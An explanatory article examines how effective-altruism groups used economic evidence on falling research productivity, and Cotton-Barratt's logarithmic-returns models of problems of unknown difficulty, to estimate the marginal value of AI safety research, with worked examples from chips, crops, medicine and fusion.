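# How falling research productivity was used to estimate the value of AI safety research

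## What research returns have to do with choosing a cause

Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problems, such as malaria, cancer or the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), to work out where more money and effort would do the most good. Many people who practise it under that name belong to effective altruism. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) describes effective altruism as both a research field that looks for the best ways of doing good and a community that tries to put them into practice.

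Suppose a scientist could go into either cancer research or AI safety research, which is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Cancer kills millions of people every year, and medical research has a good record. People who would still send the scientist to AI safety usually make two claims. The first is that advanced AI carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The second is that so many people have already worked on cancer that one more would change little, whereas few have worked on AI safety. This second claim is about the returns to research. Economists have studied those returns by measuring research productivity, the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort that produces it, and have found it falling in several fields.

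### The organisations

A small, closely connected group of organisations developed the argument from crowding. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice through guides, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one conversations. In its May 2026 strategy, it focused on making advanced AI go well and said its activities would change if it no longer considered this the most pressing problem (80,000 Hours, 2026).

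The Future of Humanity Institute was a multidisciplinary research group at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. It ran the Global Priorities Project with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. The project studied how policy makers and philanthropists should set priorities. In March 2014 its lead researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, said it had around one and a half full-time staff (Grace 2014, *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*).

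Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded AI safety since 2015, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion.

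Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and 80,000 Hours did not reach their views independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had. Sandberg records that Open Philanthropy became the institute's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. 80,000 Hours took its method for comparing problems from Open Philanthropy and developed it with the institute's staff.

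### Logarithmic returns

The marginal value of research is the good done by one more researcher or dollar, given what others already spend. It can be low even when the work as a whole does enormous good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective but less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously.

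That is a case of diminishing returns, in which each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The usual explanation is that people take the best opportunities first. In research, this would mean solving the easier problems early and leaving the harder ones to later researchers.

Returns can diminish quickly or slowly, and the argument for AI safety needs a particular rate. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work. As a formula:

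progress = k·ln(R)

Here R is cumulative effort (all the work done on the problem so far), ln is the natural logarithm, and k is a constant that is larger for fields where progress comes more easily. The slope of this curve gives the progress from one more unit of effort:

marginal progress = k/R

Since k is hard to picture, it helps to replace it with the gain per doubling, c, the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Doubling R adds k·ln(2R) − k·ln(R), which equals k·ln 2. So c = k·ln 2, and one more unit of effort is worth

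c/(R·ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.69.

Suppose each doubling of the total research effort on a problem solves 10% of it. If people have already spent 100 researcher-years, one more solves about 0.10/(100 × ln 2), or 0.14% of the whole problem. If they have spent ten times as much, 1,000 researcher-years, one more solves a tenth as much, about 0.014%.

The gain per doubling matters just as much as how crowded the field is. If doubling the research on a harder problem solves only 1% of it, the researcher-year after the first 100 also adds about 0.014%. Overestimating the gain per doubling tenfold makes a field look as good as one with a tenth of the people.

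The formula cannot hold everywhere. As R approaches zero, k/R grows without limit, which implies that the first researcher would achieve an absurd amount. Ten doublings at 10% each would finish the problem, yet the curve keeps rising after that. In an essay on the theory behind the rule, Cotton-Barratt claims logarithmic returns only over "a reasonable range" of resources and warns that the approximation can fail towards the beginning or end of a field. The warning about beginnings seems more important here, because AI safety was a very young field when Cotton-Barratt and others began to write about research returns. The Future of Humanity Institute took on its technical AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey only in 2011 and 2012.

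### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Progress on a problem is worth more if the problem is bigger. To bring this in, effective altruists use a framework that Holden Karnofsky first developed around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Open Philanthropy, according to the encyclopedia entry EA Forum's *ITN framework*. (The initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness.) In the formal version that 80,000 Hours uses, the factors are three ratios:

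- **Scale** = good done / share of the problem solved
- **Solvability** = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in effort
- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in effort / extra person or dollar

Cancer has a larger scale than malaria on this definition, because it accounts for 8% of the world's ill-health and malaria for 2.7%, in the figures 80,000 Hours cites. Ageing has a larger scale still, and few institutes work on preventing its causes, but its solvability may be low because many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about. One more person adds proportionally more to a neglected field, raising the effort of a field of 100 people by 1% and that of a field of 10,000 by 0.01%.

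When the three ratios are multiplied, the share solved and the percentage increase cancel out, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar, which is the marginal value. This is true by definition for any problem and any pattern of returns, so it doesn't support the claim that small fields are better.

If returns don't diminish, every researcher-year solves the same share of a problem, say 0.01%. After 100 researcher-years, a 1% increase in effort adds one researcher-year and solves 0.01% of the problem. After 1,000, it adds ten and solves 0.1%. Solvability has risen tenfold and neglectedness has fallen tenfold, so the value of an extra researcher hasn't changed.

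Small fields gain some advantage whenever solvability rises more slowly than effort. The advantage is fully proportional, so that a tenth of the past effort means ten times the marginal progress, only if solvability stays constant as effort grows. Constant solvability is equivalent to logarithmic returns, because if a 1% increase in effort always solves the same share of the problem, progress must follow k·ln(R). 80,000 Hours makes this assumption, saying that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically", and it defines solvability by how much of a problem a doubling of effort would solve. When 80,000 Hours adopted this definition, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggested that a doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage from a problem where progress is easy, and only 1% where progress is slow.

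Multiplying solvability per doubling by the proportional increase in research slightly understates the effect of an extra researcher-year. If solvability is 10% per doubling and 100 researcher-years have already been done, multiplication gives 10% × 1%, or 0.10% per extra year, whereas the slope of the curve gives 0.14%. The slope is steeper because the first researcher-years within a doubling achieve more than the last. This factor of 1.4 hardly matters next to the other uncertainties.

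A larger mismatch is that R in the formula measures cumulative effort, while 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by current annual spending or staff. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt shows that the two are proportional if spending grows at a steady rate, so using annual figures doesn't distort comparisons between fields that grow equally fast. But a young, fast-growing field has less past work behind it than an old, slower-growing field with the same budget, so annual figures make it look more crowded than it is.

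Comparing two fields also requires assuming that they are equally solvable, since solvability can be constant within each field but differ between them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cancer research has 100,000 researcher-years behind it and AI safety has 1,000. Crowding then favours AI safety by a factor of 100. But if doubling the research effort would solve 10% of cancer and only 0.1% of AI safety, that advantage disappears, and the comparison depends only on scale. Scale depends heavily on values. 80,000 Hours assesses it mainly by a problem's significance for future generations, which gives extinction risks much more weight, and it acknowledges that people with other values would apply the framework differently.

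### From falling productivity to the value of a researcher

The economic evidence supports the case for AI safety through an inference with four steps:

1. Research productivity falls as a field does more research.
2. So the returns to research diminish.
3. So they diminish logarithmically.
4. So one more AI safety researcher is worth a stated amount, such as a certain reduction in existential risk.

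Economists have found research effort rising and research productivity falling in chips, crop yields and medicine. Research productivity is an average, a year's progress divided by that year's effort. It could fall because earlier researchers used up the easy discoveries, in which case cumulative effort is the right thing to count to estimate a newcomer's returns. It could also fall because more teams now duplicate one another's work, or because regulators ask for larger trials. A newcomer might still face poor returns in those cases, but the amount of past work would be a bad guide to how poor.

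A logarithmic curve is harder to justify, because many other curves also flatten. If progress grew with the square root of effort, returns would still diminish, but a hundredfold increase in past effort would cut marginal progress only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold under the logarithmic rule. In the invented comparison above, AI safety's advantage from being less crowded would shrink from 100 to 10 if both fields followed a square-root curve with the same constant. So evidence that returns diminish isn't enough to determine how much better the smaller field is.

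The last step requires values for how much effort people have already put into AI safety, what doubling that effort would achieve, and how much good a solution would do. Data on transistors or maize yields don't provide these. 80,000 Hours says that solvability scores usually rest on judgement calls when a problem needs innovative techniques. In the March 2014 conversation that Grace summarised, Cotton-Barratt favoured a fairly high degree of quantification but warned that people can be "duped by thinking you have a formula".

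People also didn't do the work in the logical order of the four steps. At the time of that same conversation, Cotton-Barratt was already writing a paper on projects whose difficulty nobody knows, using nuclear fusion spending as the example. The question had come out of the project's work on unprecedented technological risks. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published in July 2014, derived logarithmic expected returns from ignorance about how hard a single problem is. The essay linking that model to scale, solvability and neglectedness followed in December. In February 2015, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) extended the claim to whole fields, with data on drug approvals and on experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry accumulates production. 80,000 Hours published its quantitative framework in 2016.

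The economists' working paper on chips, crops and medicine came out in 2017, too late to have been a source for the Oxford models. Anyone who cites it in support of logarithmic returns is using it to check a formula that Cotton-Barratt had already chosen for other reasons.

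## What the data on chips, crops and medicine show

The main evidence for falling research productivity comes from a test of growth theory. Many economic models assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant percentage rate. This implies that research productivity stays the same, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in fields where they could measure both the research and its results. They found research effort rising and research productivity falling almost everywhere. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) reported the same result in the final version, published in the *American Economic Review*.

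### Measuring effort and progress

The economists measure research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives an "effective number of researchers". A laboratory that spends $10 million in a year when such graduates earn $50,000 counts as 200 effective researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment. Dividing by average earnings stops a general pay rise from looking like extra research. Less able recruits also count for less, if they earn less.

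For progress, they mostly use the yearly percentage growth of something countable, such as transistors on a chip or bushels per acre. So

research productivity = yearly percentage growth / effective researchers

The percentage is a convention from growth theory, in which a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their paper might be more accurately titled "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" This choice of measure matters a lot when inferring logarithmic returns from their data.

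### The numbers

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. That is growth of 35% a year with continuous compounding. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers at semiconductor firms and equipment makers rose 18-fold, or about 6.7% a year. The economists treat the 35% as constant over the whole period instead of measuring each year's growth, so research productivity, as they define it, fell by the same factor of 18.

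The crop data are less consistent. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by around 1.5% a year. From 1969 to 2009, research on better seeds rose about 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and sixfold for wheat. Research productivity fell by a factor of 52 for corn, 19 for soybeans, 12 for wheat and 4 for cotton. Yield growth also slowed for corn.

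For medicine, Bloom and colleagues change the unit. Life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade, not by a steady percentage, so they count years of life saved. They multiply the share of deaths that a disease causes by the years lost per death and by the percentage fall in its mortality. Spending by disease is hard to find, so they measure effort by the number of scientific publications on the disease, or only those that report clinical trials. (They also count new drugs, where approvals showed little trend while effort rose ninefold.)

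In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 this had fallen to just over one. For breast cancer, it fell from around 16 years to less than one. Before this decline, between 1975 and the mid-1980s, research productivity rose substantially for both breast cancer and cancer as a whole.

For the US economy, progress means growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital don't explain. Effort, which here includes spending on software, books and films as well as R&D, has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort; slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

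Because a handful of fields might be unrepresentative, the economists also examined listed American firms from 1980 to 2015, measuring progress by growth in sales, employment and market value. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average. It rose at a minority of firms and stayed constant at hardly any.

### From two trends to a curve

These results clearly contradict the assumption of constant research productivity. However, they may not support logarithmic returns, and the reason is easiest to see with chips.

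Let D be chip density, meaning the number of transistors on a chip. It grows at 35% a year while research effort grows at 6.7%. If effort has always grown at that rate, cumulative effort R grows at 6.7% too. (The data start in 1971, so the earlier research has to come from an assumption. This one makes it equal to about 15 years of work at the 1971 level.) Both quantities are then exponential in time, and eliminating time gives

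ln D = (0.35/0.067)·ln R + constant

or, since 0.35/0.067 is about 5.2,

D ∝ R^5.2

Effort doubles about every ten years, and density doubles about five times in that period. Each doubling of effort therefore adds about five doublings of density, so the *number of doublings* is logarithmic in cumulative effort. Density itself grows as roughly the fifth power of effort, which means increasing returns. On these trends, density grew about 3.4 million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while effort grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors that each researcher added to a chip per year must have risen about 190,000-fold.

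Research in the chip industry has had sharply diminishing returns if progress is measured in doublings of the number of transistors on a chip, but enormously increasing returns if it is measured in transistors added.

Bloom and colleagues have their own parameter, β, for how fast ideas get harder to find. It comes from the equation

growth rate of A = α·S/A^β

where A is the level of output (density, yield or productivity), S is the current year's effort and α is a constant. When A rises by 1%, research productivity falls by about β%. Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up over time, starting from zero, gives A^β/β = αR, so

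A ∝ R^(1/β)

Output is therefore proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β. For chips, the estimated β is 0.2, so output rises with the fifth power of cumulative effort. Each researcher-year adds more to the level of output than the one before if β is below 1, and less if β is above 1.

Under the logarithmic rule, a researcher-year is worth a tenth as much once past effort is ten times as large. The figures below give what the power laws imply for the same comparison when progress is measured in absolute units of output. The crop figures count only research on seeds.

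| Field | β in Bloom and colleagues | Power of cumulative effort, 1/β | Output added by one researcher-year after tenfold past effort, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Sales of listed firms | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Cotton yield | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| US productivity | 3.4 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Soybean yield | 6.3 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Wheat yield | 6.8 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
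| Corn yield | 7.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| *Logarithmic rule* | – | – | *0.10* |

If progress means percentage growth instead, every field has 0.10 in the last column, because the logarithm of a power law is always a logarithmic function. The fields then differ only in how much they gain per doubling.

Measured in bushels per acre, three of the four crops come close to the logarithmic rule, partly because yields have only about doubled. Over such a short range, a curve like R^0.14 is nearly indistinguishable from a logarithm. For the economy as a whole, the loss from crowding is about half what the rule implies. For chips, the rule implies an effect in the wrong direction.

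Medicine has no β, because its unit was never a percentage, but it allows a more direct check. Under logarithmic returns research productivity is proportional to 1/R, so it should fall by the same factor that cumulative effort rises. With annual effort standing in for cumulative effort, the comparison looks like this:

| Disease | Measure of effort | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity |
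|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Publications | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold |
| | Clinical trials | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Publications | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold |
| | Clinical trials | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| | Clinical trials | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |

Returns to heart disease research fit the logarithmic rule almost perfectly. Returns diminished faster than the rule predicts for breast cancer research, and more slowly for cancer research as a whole. The heart disease result is probably the study's best support for the rule, since years of life are something an altruist might want more of. However, a substantial part of the fall in heart disease deaths came from fewer people getting the disease, and the calculation relates the whole fall to the number of publications, though other factors may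 have contributed.

### Which unit matters

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, accepts that progress is getting harder in the specification the economists chose, but asks why that specification should be the benchmark. It is a good benchmark for growth theory, which is about percentage growth. But someone choosing between causes wants to know how much good one more researcher would do. A percentage increase in transistors or maize is a measure of that good only if each doubling is worth about as much as the last.

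Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, describes the finding as exponential growth in the number of researchers without exponential growth in various measures of research progress. That is right if progress means each year's percentage growth, but chip density itself has grown exponentially, and much faster than the number of researchers.

80,000 Hours defines solvability by the share of a problem solved, which is a different kind of quantity from chip density. Chip density doubled more than twenty times between 1971 and 2014, but the share of a problem solved can't exceed 100%, so it can double that many times only if it starts near zero. To apply the chip result to a problem like AI safety, one would have to specify how many "doublings" of safety make up a solution and whether they are equally valuable, and the chip data don't show either.

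### What counts as research effort

Critics mostly dispute the interpretation of the measurements. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable consensus about what the data show, despite intense debate. According to the blog Nintil, Böing and Hünermund extended the finding beyond the United States in 2020. There is less agreement about the size of the decline. Soft Machines' *Physical limits and diminishing returns of innovation* finds a decline plausible but considers the attempt to quantify it crude.

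The wage used to deflate research spending is one source of uncertainty. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able. Graduate earnings would then understate the rise in pay for researchers of a given quality, and the economists would overestimate the increase in researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) redo the calculations in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* with two other deflators, one that grows 1% a year faster than graduate wages and one that follows GDP per person. The yearly fall in research productivity shrinks modestly, from 6.8% to between 5.6% and 5.8% for chips and from 9.9% to around 8.8% for corn. β for chips is still 0.2.

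The choice of which research to count makes more difference. Large electronics firms do many kinds of research, so the economists have to decide how much of it to count towards Moore's law. Their "narrow" measure weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors. For Intel, this share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. On this measure, research effort rises eightfold rather than 18-fold. On a broader measure, it rises 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one young company.

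Research productivity falls in every version, but the exponent varies. An eightfold rise in effort would make density proportional to about the seventh power of cumulative effort, and a 26-fold rise to somewhat less than the fifth. Bloom and colleagues point out that spillovers, such as a discovery elsewhere in materials science that improves chips, would raise measured research productivity and so can't explain a decline unless they were larger in the early years. This is a fair defence of their conclusion, but the exponent may still be too high. If outsiders supplied part of the 35% growth, the chip firms' own research achieved less than the fifth power suggests.

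For crops, the estimated change in research productivity depends on whether pesticide and herbicide research is counted. Including it reduces the fall for corn from 52-fold to 12-fold. For cotton, it turns a fourfold fall into a rise. The economists had no direct data on how much private crop-protection spending went to each crop, so they averaged three related measures and interpolated between the years they had figures for. The cotton estimate in particular seems too fragile to support any conclusion about the shape of returns.

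### New product lines

Research productivity might fall in every existing product line without falling across the economy as a whole, because researchers can start new lines. Engineers moved from steam to electricity, then to the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor.

Bloom and colleagues answer with the extreme case, in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones. A constant number of researchers should then produce constant growth for the whole economy. They get the 41-fold decline because the number of researchers has risen enormously and growth hasn't.

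They acknowledge that research productivity could still be constant for inventing new products if every additional researcher worked on improving existing ones. They consider this unlikely, because they know of no growth model in which the population grows but the number of people inventing new products doesn't.

The argument from crowding in cause prioritisation doesn't depend much on who is right here, because it requires only that returns fall within a field, which both sides accept. The dispute does affect where to draw a field's boundary. A field where new lines of research keep opening is less crowded than its total of past researcher-years suggests, because much of that work went into lines that newcomers needn't enter.

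### Ideas or markets

A more recent challenge is that ideas may be as easy to find as ever while something else slows growth. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a late 2025 essay in Asterisk, gives the example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers don't buy, because switching is risky or they haven't heard of them. Yields would stagnate, and an economist who measured ideas by yields would wrongly blame the breeders.

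The essay relies mainly on a study of American firms, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (latest version Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026). They linked US patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021, so they could study how research spending relates to patents separately from how patents relate to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among listed firms, which Bloom and colleagues had studied, but those firms account for a shrinking share of patents. When Fort and colleagues counted only "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, patents per dollar rose among listed firms too.

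They divide research spending by consumer prices rather than wages. Wages usually grow faster than prices, so this makes measured research effort grow faster and patents per unit of effort look worse. They still find that patents per unit of effort increased.

If researchers are still producing ideas, something must be keeping those ideas from producing as much growth. Fort and colleagues find that the link between a firm's patents and its growth has held steady, but that factors common to all firms predict lower growth after 2002. The Asterisk essay attributes the lower growth to markets becoming worse at rewarding innovative firms. It cites work by Decker and colleagues, who found less productive firms gaining market share from more productive ones, but does not explain why this happened.

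This explanation fits the figures for sales and for the whole economy, because many things can keep a laboratory advance from showing up in them. It is much less convincing for chips. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, so there was no stagnation for markets to explain, but sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers.

Patents, like transistors, are counted individually, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure progress as percentage growth. In their equation, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), which rises as ideas accumulate whenever β is below 1. Firms could therefore get more patents per researcher every year even as each 1% of growth took more research. Rising patent productivity conflicts with a β of 3.4, the estimate for the US economy, only if patents are a good measure of ideas and output grows in step with ideas. Fort and colleagues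 consider the second condition a strong assumption, and they accept that patents miss many inventions.

Their study also contains direct evidence about what extra research achieves. A 10% rise in a firm's R&D was associated with a rise in its patents of about 2.6% in the late 1970s and about 4.8% in the 2010s. They emphasise the improvement, since it contradicts the idea that research has become less effective. But even the later figure implies that a firm which doubles its research gets only about 39% more patents. Such diminishing returns to current effort can exist whether or not earlier researchers used up the easy ideas. The estimates are a rough guide at best because, as the economists say, they aren't causal.

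### How much two trends can establish

Fort and colleagues also argue that an economist can make the equation match any data by choosing a different β for each field and period, a criticism that applies to every value of β. For chips, β is 6.8 divided by 35. This is a ratio of two growth rates, and calculating it doesn't test whether a power law, a logarithm or something else connects effort with progress. If two quantities each grow at a steady rate, plotting their logarithms against each other always gives a straight line, even if one has little to do with the other.

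*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods economists use to estimate such equations. It concludes that statistical techniques are valuable but can't fully overcome uncertainty about measurement and about the model itself.

The chip data show how serious this can be. Suppose that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so that the equation should contain S^λ instead of S, with λ below 1. Steady trends then determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 1 with a β of about 0.2 fits the data exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of about 0.1. But if the industry doubled its researchers for a single year, that year's progress would double under the first version and rise by only 41% under the second. One extra researcher would add half as much that year under the second version as under the first.

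Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, partly because dividing by wages already accounts for less able recruits. With λ at 0.75, research productivity still falls in nearly every field, but more slowly. The exceptions are cotton with crop protection research included, where productivity was already rising with λ at 1, and cancer as a whole measured by publications, where a slight decline becomes a slight rise.

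"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also mentions causes of falling research productivity unrelated to using up ideas. Established firms may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, or cuts in basic research may have made applied research less productive. The appendix cites a suggestion by Akcigit and Liu that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends.

### Long histories and measurable output

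Bloom and colleagues chose fields where they could get the best measures of effort and results. Chips, crops, medicine and the US economy all have records going back at least three decades, and each has an output, such as transistors, that people could count in the same way throughout. The researchers needed that consistency to calculate a growth rate, which they then divided by the number of researchers in the field.

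AI safety research has no comparable data. Researchers can count papers or compare test scores, but there is no agreed quantity whose doubling would mean that AI had become twice as safe, and the catastrophe they most want to prevent hasn't happened. The field's short history is also a problem. The calculation for chips uses annual effort as a proxy for cumulative effort, which requires long, steady growth that a young field lacks.

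Research productivity in a young field may also still be rising. In cancer research it rose for about a decade before it fell, and Bloom and colleagues infer that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. Early researchers may be developing methods that make later work more productive. If AI safety was at that stage when effective altruists began to recommend it, a researcher's direct contribution to solving the problem could have been smaller than it would be a few years later. The logarithmic rule, by contrast, would put that contribution at its highest when the field was smallest.

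## The Oxford model of a single problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt's model, published in July 2014, is meant for problems that people have to solve only once. It measures progress by the chance that somebody has found the solution. This means it needs no countable output such as transistors or bushels, and it avoids the choice of unit that mattered so much for chips.

Cotton-Barratt's examples of problems of unknown difficulty include building an economical fusion reactor, proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture (a claim about prime numbers), and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a planner could estimate its cost fairly well. Nobody can estimate the difficulty of fusion or the conjecture, even to within a factor of ten. Dividing such a problem into parts may not help, because one part might contain nearly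 all the difficulty.

### The box

The model gives each problem a difficulty, D. The problem is solved once total effort reaches D, and any smaller effort achieves nothing. If people knew D, a graph of success against effort would be a single step. Since they don't, their expectation of success rises gradually as effort increases.

How gradually depends on what they believe about D. Cotton-Barratt suggests counting someone as ignorant of even D's order of magnitude if, for every difficulty X, they give at most a 30% chance that D lies between X and 10X. Such beliefs must cover at least a 2,000-fold range.

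A realistic curve for such beliefs would probably have one broad hump when drawn against the logarithm of D. The model replaces the hump with a rectangle, the "box", in which ln D is equally likely to fall anywhere between ln x and ln y. Here x is the least effort that could plausibly solve the problem and y is the most. The chance of success by the time effort reaches z is the share of the box to the left of z:

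chance of success by z = ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

Doubling z adds ln 2/ln(y/x) to this chance, wherever z is inside the box. These are logarithmic returns. If x is 10 researcher-years and y is 100,000, each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points. One more unit of effort adds

1/(z·ln(y/x))

That is the chance as judged before anyone has started. Someone deciding whether to join the work also knows that z units have already failed, so D must be larger than z. Removing the part of the box to the left of z and scaling up the rest gives

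1/(z·ln(y/z))

For the same box, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Researcher-years so far | Chance from one more, judged before the start | Chance from one more, given failure so far | Chance of success in the next doubling, given failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.14% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.011% | 0.022% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.0011% | 0.0043% | 30% |

If all work so far has failed, ten times as much past effort makes the next researcher-year only five to seven times less likely to solve the problem, because the failed work has also narrowed the range in which D can lie. The chance starts to rise again once z passes about 37% of y, but that seems to be an artefact of the box's sharp right-hand edge, and the formula probably shouldn't be trusted there.

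### The Pareto version

Cotton-Barratt also considers someone with no idea at all of the scale of the difficulty. Their beliefs should look the same whether they count effort in hours or centuries, which implies a power law. After z units have failed, D then follows a Pareto distribution, and the chance from one more unit is

α/z

where α is a constant that is higher for problems likely to yield sooner. With α at 0.15, the next doubling always has about a 10% chance of success, however many doublings have failed. Ten times as much past effort now makes the next unit exactly ten times less promising. The disadvantage is that α is hard to estimate. An upper limit on the difficulty is easier to think about, which is a reason to prefer the box.

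The Pareto version comes from *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013), which applied it to the time until researchers have a clear path to artificial general intelligence. Fallenstein and Mennen justified it partly by extending Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose every unit of effort has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. A long run of failures suggests that it is low, and with a suitable starting belief the estimate falls as α/z. The estimate falls because researchers have seen more failures, not because they have used up the easy ideas.

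A Pareto distribution also puts a lot of probability on success fairly soon. *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, quotes the conclusion that people should therefore emphasize short-term strategies much more than they would under a normal distribution with the same median.

### Why productivity data can't settle it

In both versions the 1/z comes from ignorance about D, and neither version uses data on research productivity. In a companion essay on whole fields, Cotton-Barratt describes the single-problem result as holding "ex ante", meaning that it describes expectations formed before anyone knows how hard the problem is, while a graph drawn afterwards would still show one step.

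The finding that chip research needed 18 times as many researchers is not evidence for or against this argument. A suitable test would need data on how much effort many solved problems took. The closest evidence is AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The time to a proof roughly followed an exponential distribution with a half-life of about 100 years, so an open conjecture had about the same chance of being resolved each year, however old it was.

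The Pareto version predicts this constant yearly chance of a solution if the effort on a typical conjecture grew at a steady percentage rate. With 2% growth a year, α would be about 0.35. But if effort stayed constant, the same record would mean that each year of work had the same chance of success as the one before, with no diminishing returns. AI Impacts recorded dates rather than effort, so its data can't distinguish the two. It also warns of biases, since the sample contains only conjectures that people remember as notable.

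### From a chance of success to a value

The value of working on a problem depends on the chance of solving it and on whether someone else might soon solve it anyway. In his follow-up essay of December 2014, Cotton-Barratt argues that extra work on a solvable problem mainly makes the solution arrive sooner. If a solution is worth B a year, getting it a month sooner is worth B/12.

Let R now stand for what everyone else spends in the current year, rather than for cumulative effort. Suppose this spending grows at a rate f and doesn't react to an extra dollar from a new donor. The dollar stays in the cumulative total for good, so the total reaches D slightly sooner. If the solution comes in year n, when others are spending Rₙ, the dollar brings it forward by 1/Rₙ years and is worth B/Rₙ. The expected value is then the sum over all future years of

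(chance of a solution in year n) × B/Rₙ

Under steady growth, cumulative spending rises by the same percentage every year and crosses an equal slice of the box. It takes about ln(y/z)/f years to reach y. If p is the chance of success by then, the chance in any one year is about p·f/ln(y/z). Budgets grow over time, so a dollar speeds up a late solution less than an early one, and adding up 1/Rₙ over the years gives roughly 1/(R·f). Multiplying the pieces together, f cancels:

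value per dollar ≈ pB/(R·ln(y/z))

Cotton-Barratt includes a second benefit: an earlier solution frees money that others would have spent on the problem. Counting this benefit rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of two.

The worked example is nuclear fusion. Suppose the world spends $5 billion a year on it, a working reactor would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending has grown 100-fold. Then

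0.5 × 1,000/(5 × 4.6) ≈ 22

so an extra dollar would produce about $22 of benefit for society. Cotton-Barratt takes this as a sign that the world may be significantly underinvesting in fusion, and says that a more careful calculation with better-researched numbers might be justified.

The estimate depends much more on some inputs than others. If the 50% chance applied to a 10,000-fold increase in spending instead of a 100-fold one, the benefit would still be $11 per dollar. If fusion were worth $100 billion a year, or had a 5% chance of success, the benefit would be about $2 per dollar. The formula also assumes that the benefit grows with the economy, fast enough to cancel discounting. With a constant benefit and a discount rate equal to the growth of spending, the estimate would fall from $22 to $11.

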